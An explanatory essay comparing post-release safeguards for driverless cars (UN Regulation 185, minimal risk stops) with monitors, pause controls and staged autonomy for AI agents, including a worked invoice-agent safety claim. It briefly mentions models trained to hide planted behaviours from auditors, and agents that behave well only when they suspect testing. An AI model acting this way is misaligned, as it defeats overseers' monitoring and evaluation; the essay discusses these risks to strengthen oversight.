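Training may be less able to suppress signals in activations than to change outputs, but the evidence doesn't establish this. Internal tools gave no average advantage on the *AuditBench* models with the strongest training against confession. Outside testers should therefore also try their tools on models with planted behaviours and on clean ones, and publish the rates of missed behaviours and false alarms. Otherwise, when they find nothing in a new model, nobody will know how likely they were to find a problem that was there.

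## What has to replace the human once the system is released?

Even a careful inspection can miss a fault, and if nobody watches each decision, something else has to catch that fault once the system is in use. Regulators of driverless cars already plan for this. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that sets international vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for cars that do all their own driving. The rules require manufacturers to show that a car is safe before they sell it and to monitor how it performs on the road afterwards.

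The rules come in two versions with much the same technical content. UN Regulation No. 185 binds the countries that apply it, which can include EU members and Japan, and they accept each other's approvals. The other, a Global Technical Regulation, is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China. Each country in that group decides whether and how to adopt it, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Regulation No. 185 can't enter into force before the end of January 2027, because a formal notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from 30 July to object to it, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules would probably take effect in about a month.

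### What the UN rules ask of a manufacturer

A manufacturer needs an audited safety management system, which is a set of procedures for handling safety from development to use on the road. The manufacturer tests the car in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, and has to show that these tests are credible. It then submits a safety case, an argument that the car drives at least as well as a competent and careful human. After release, it monitors the fleet and reports serious events to the authorities. Each car also carries a recorder for safety data. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the reporting as a feedback loop for regulators.

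Japan's representative told the forum in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). This is sensible because no affordable official test could cover enough miles to establish an upper limit on the death rate, and a manufacturer can tune a car to pass a fixed test, as Volkswagen did with emissions.

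It also makes the regulator's job harder, because officials have to judge a long argument written by the manufacturer without a pass mark. In September 2026, the UK listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching assessment instructions (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Japan raised another problem, which concerns cars in which one AI model does everything from perception to decisions. Investigators may be unable to reproduce such a car's failure or find its cause, so reporting the failure may not lead to a reliable fix. The motoring federation FIA calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026).

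### Limits, detection and a safe stop

Fleet monitoring comes too late to help the passengers of a car that is about to make a mistake. The car itself has to detect when conditions turn bad and stop somewhere safe, as a good driver would.

Software can enforce some limits of the operational design domain directly. A map can keep a car off freeways, and a speed limiter can hold it below 45 miles per hour, whatever the rest of the driving software decides. Other limits are only as reliable as the car's perception, because the car has to recognise when they apply. Waymo could take its whole fleet off freeways, but its cars repeatedly failed to recognise closed lanes.

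*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) allows a fully automated vehicle to slow down, ask a remote operator for help or carry out a "minimal risk manoeuvre" when it reaches the edge of its operating domain or a part fails. The manoeuvre ends in a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The remote operator can confirm a manoeuvre that a stationary vehicle proposes but may not drive the vehicle. After the stop, the operator may ask the vehicle to move itself to a better place nearby, at no more than 6 km/h.

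Some cars still have a fallback person who may look away from the road but has to take over when asked. If that person doesn't respond, the UN rules require the car to reach a safe stop by itself, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by AUTOCRYPT, which sells vehicle security software. China's mandatory national standard contains a similar requirement and applies to new types of car from July 2027, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

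The UN rules call the stopped state a "mitigated risk condition". They specify when a car must reach it but not how, according to a summary of draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. The car might stop in its lane, pull onto the shoulder, leave the highway or find a parking spot, and these choices carry very different risks. Another vehicle may hit a car that stops in a fast lane, but in the Cruise crash, pulling over was the dangerous choice. Inspectors therefore have to test the safe stop as thoroughly as they test ordinary driving.

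Reports from the road may also leave out bad stops. Manufacturers have to report when a car needed to reach the mitigated risk condition and failed. But *ADS* (2026), a proposal from the engineering standards body SAE, noted in April that the text doesn't require a report when the car stops in an unsafe place. A robotaxi that stops in front of a fire station could count as having reached the condition. In September, the UK listed the duties that follow such a stop among its open questions.

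### The same substitutes for an agent

AI agents can have similar protections:

| What a watching human does | Substitute in a car | Substitute for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the system within its limits | Map and speed restrictions | Permissions the agent can't change |
| Notices trouble | Checks for faults and for leaving the domain | A monitor that runs separately from the agent |
| Stops the system | A manoeuvre to a safe stop | A pause, or loss of access to tools |
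| Repairs the damage | Rarely possible after a crash | Backups, cancelled payments |
| Learns from the mistake | Fleet data and incident reports | Action logs and incident reports |

The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), is a report on AI safety research from more than 100 contributors in 13 countries. A companion report on agents describes how companies put protections into practice. The monitor should run independently and not rely on the agent's own account of its work. Staff should be able to pause, redirect or stop the agent, and reverse its actions, through controls it can't tamper with. The company can also respond in stages. For example, it might first slow the agent's tool calls, then cut off its access to sensitive data, and shut it down only if that fails.

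Stopping an agent is safe only if the systems it was changing are left in a consistent state. If a monitor halts an agent halfway through moving customer records, half may be in the old database and half in the new one. The companion report cites a suggestion from Google Cloud to group actions into bundles that staff can reverse as a unit, so the company can always return to the last complete bundle. This doesn't work for emails or payments unless other software delays sending them.

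The companion report's release principle is "validated deployment", which means that the evidence needed for release should depend on how much the agent can do, how independently it acts, and how sensitive its work is. Approval also has to continue after release, because an agent that stores memories and reads new material may behave differently a month later. Developers can save copies of its memory and restore an earlier one if its behaviour drifts.

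Under this approach, an agent earns independence in stages. It might ask permission for most actions at first, then less often as it proves reliable. Amazon's cloud business proposes that an agent automatically lose some independence after a security problem. These measures can limit the harm from mistakes and attacks, but the companion report explicitly leaves out agents that work as engineered and pursue the wrong goals. A model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested could earn independence in the same way as a reliable one.

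### What European law requires during use

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. In the version consolidated on 27 July 2026, shown in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing a system in use must be able to understand its limits, watch for anomalies, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. This safe state is similar to the minimal risk condition for cars.

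Article 14 requires oversight measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, but it doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some police and border uses are exempt from this rule. For most high-risk systems, then, someone who supervises from a distance could be enough, provided they can notice a problem and intervene in time.

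The Singapore companion report accepts that people can't approve every action in a long task, and recommends that they decide at chosen points. It cites a Singapore government framework that lists four triggers for these decisions: high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits set by the user. The framework is more practical for agents than Article 14, but it isn't binding. Neither specifies how much of an agent's work can safely go ahead without review.

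### Measuring how much work can skip review

A company can test this statistically. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, describe a method from the AI data company Scale AI that assesses the agent and its human reviewers together:

1. The agent completes a set of representative cases and states how confident it is in each answer.
2. On half of the cases, the company picks a confidence threshold. It accepts answers above the threshold and sends the rest to a person. It chooses the threshold that needs the least review while meeting a target for overall accuracy, with some margin.
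3. The company fixes the threshold and checks it on the other half. The arrangement qualifies only if the lower 95% confidence bound on accuracy meets the target.

The researchers tried this on 16 AI systems and 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. The target was 76% correct. Working alone, GPT-5.4 got 72.8% right and Claude Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. To qualify, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of its cases to review, but Sonnet 5 had to send only 29.6%, because low confidence was a better sign of error in Sonnet 5's answers. Across the 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well a system's confidence identified its mistakes.

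A third model, GLM-5.2, would have needed review for only 10.9% of cases, and its combined accuracy on the second half was 76.2%. It still failed because the lower bound was about 72.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five levels of confidence, so no threshold short of full review met the target.

These results depend heavily on Chatrath and colleagues' assumption that human reviewers would get 90% of the flagged cases right. Nobody reviewed those cases in the experiment. If reviewers got only 70% right, combined accuracy would fall by about six percentage points for Sonnet 5 and eight for GPT-5.4, more than the five-point margin built into the threshold. The 90% figure may well be too high, since reviewers receive the cases on which the agent was least confident. Chatrath and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting the lowest reviewer accuracy at which the arrangement still qualifies, so that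 an employer can check whether its own reviewers reach it.

The 76% accuracy target is also low. Under the same assumption, sending every case to a person would give 90% accuracy, so a hospital that settles for 76% accepts more than twice as many errors in return for less human work. The method shows how much accuracy is lost, but the hospital has to decide whether that loss is acceptable. The result also stops applying if the agent, its tools or the kinds of case change significantly.

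### A safety claim with conditions attached

READY doesn't support the claim that an agent is safe or reliable in general. It supports a claim about one agent doing one kind of work, with a stated amount of review by people who are good enough at it. Other safeguards change the claim in the same way, from "the system is safe" to "the system is safe while these conditions hold, and a breach will be noticed in time". That needs evidence about how the system behaves within the conditions, how often they fail, and how often a failure goes unnoticed:

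Harm rate ≤ failure rate within the conditions + (breach rate × share of breaches missed)

The formula pessimistically assumes that every missed breach does harm. It also assumes that a breach caught in time does no harm, and the developer has to check that assumption.

Suppose an agent pays 10,000 supplier invoices a day. The developer claims that the agent behaves safely if the supplier is on an approved list, the amount is under $5,000, the type of invoice is familiar, and the model and its tools are the versions tested. Ordinary payment software enforces the first two conditions and blocks any change of version. It also holds every payment for 24 hours. A separate monitor looks for unfamiliar invoices and keeps those payments on hold until a person checks them.

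| Part of the claim | Evidence | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments on familiar invoices | 30,000 realistic test invoices, no errors | 1 in 10,000 |
| Unfamiliar invoices | The company's past records | 1 in 1,000 |
| Unfamiliar invoices the monitor misses | 300 planted examples, none missed | 1 in 100 |

Familiar invoices then cause at most one wrong payment a day. About ten unfamiliar invoices arrive daily, and the monitor misses at most one in 100 of them, or one every ten days. The total is at most 1.1 wrong payments a day, worth up to $5,500. Without the monitor, the limit would be 11 a day. The two limits from testing each have 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence.

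The 24-hour hold defines "in time", but it also makes the claim depend on the staff. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of familiar invoices, the staff receive about 100 false alarms a day along with ten real ones. If they get careless and release a fifth of the correctly flagged invoices, that adds two wrong payments a day and nearly triples the total. The developer therefore has to test the staff as well as the monitor.

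In-service monitoring can show when the claim is no longer true. If alarms rise from about 110 a day to 300, the invoices have probably changed, and the test results may no longer apply. The company should then stop new payments, keep the existing ones on hold and give the work to staff, which is this agent's version of a minimal risk condition.

### Who inspects the safeguards?

One objection to automatic safeguards is that somebody has to inspect each of them before release too. The monitor in the example needed 300 tests, and they covered only the kinds of unfamiliar invoice its developers had thought of. A dishonest supplier could design an invoice to fool both the agent and the monitor.

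The objection is correct, but a safeguard can be much easier to inspect than the agent it protects, as the $5,000 limit is. The monitor also has a simpler job than the agent, because it only has to recognize unusual invoices, not decide what to pay. Its developers can make it cautious, since a false alarm takes only a few minutes of someone's time. They can also keep testing it after release. Ten planted invoices a day would add 300 tests each month, and the hold would stop any money from leaving.

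An AI monitor is harder to trust than a payment limit, and it may fail on the same cases as the agent if developers build both from similar models. The formula allows for this because it assumes the agent mishandles everything the monitor misses. Multiplying the two miss rates instead would assume that the agent and monitor fail independently, a mistake Butler and Finelli warned about in aircraft software. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues add that AI companies increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, so people may struggle to verify the oversight. Developers should therefore use simple barriers against the worst harms and AI monitors for the rest.

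### Learning at the public's expense

Another objection is that monitoring a released system means waiting for it to fail, and its failures sometimes harm people who never agreed to take part, such as the pedestrian who ended up under the Cruise car.

Releasing a system in stages reduces the number of people exposed. Suppose a fault causes serious harm in one task in 10,000, and the developer needs a day to withdraw the system after the first case. In a trial of 1,000 tasks a day, the first case appears after about ten days, and the fault harms one or two people. If the developer had started with 10 million tasks a day, the fault would have caused serious harm about 1,000 times on the first day. But staging does little about faults too rare to appear in a small trial.

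Developers can also learn from events that cause no harm. The European Commission tested two warning signs on driving records that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. Crashes are so rare that most alarms based on these signs would still be false, so the signs are better for spotting trends across a fleet than for judging one car. Agents have an advantage over cars because every bad payment the company cancels during the 24-hour hold reveals a fault without costing a supplier anything.

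Neither measure settles the question of consent. The EU's AI Act requires consent from participants when developers test high-risk systems in real conditions, and the Singapore Consensus recommends a cautious rollout, as in clinical trials, for products that may affect mental health. But pedestrians can't opt out of meeting a robotaxi the way patients can refuse to join a trial, so a regulator has to decide on their behalf. Delaying a release also causes harm if the new system is safer than what it replaces, as Waymo's cars seem to be on city streets.

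A developer should rely on learning from a system's use after release only to the extent that people can recover from the first failures. A company can probably get back most of the money an invoice agent sends to the wrong supplier. A hospital can't undo a fatal dose, so an agent that orders drugs needs a barrier that makes such a dose impossible, and the hospital has to know the barrier works before any patient depends on it.
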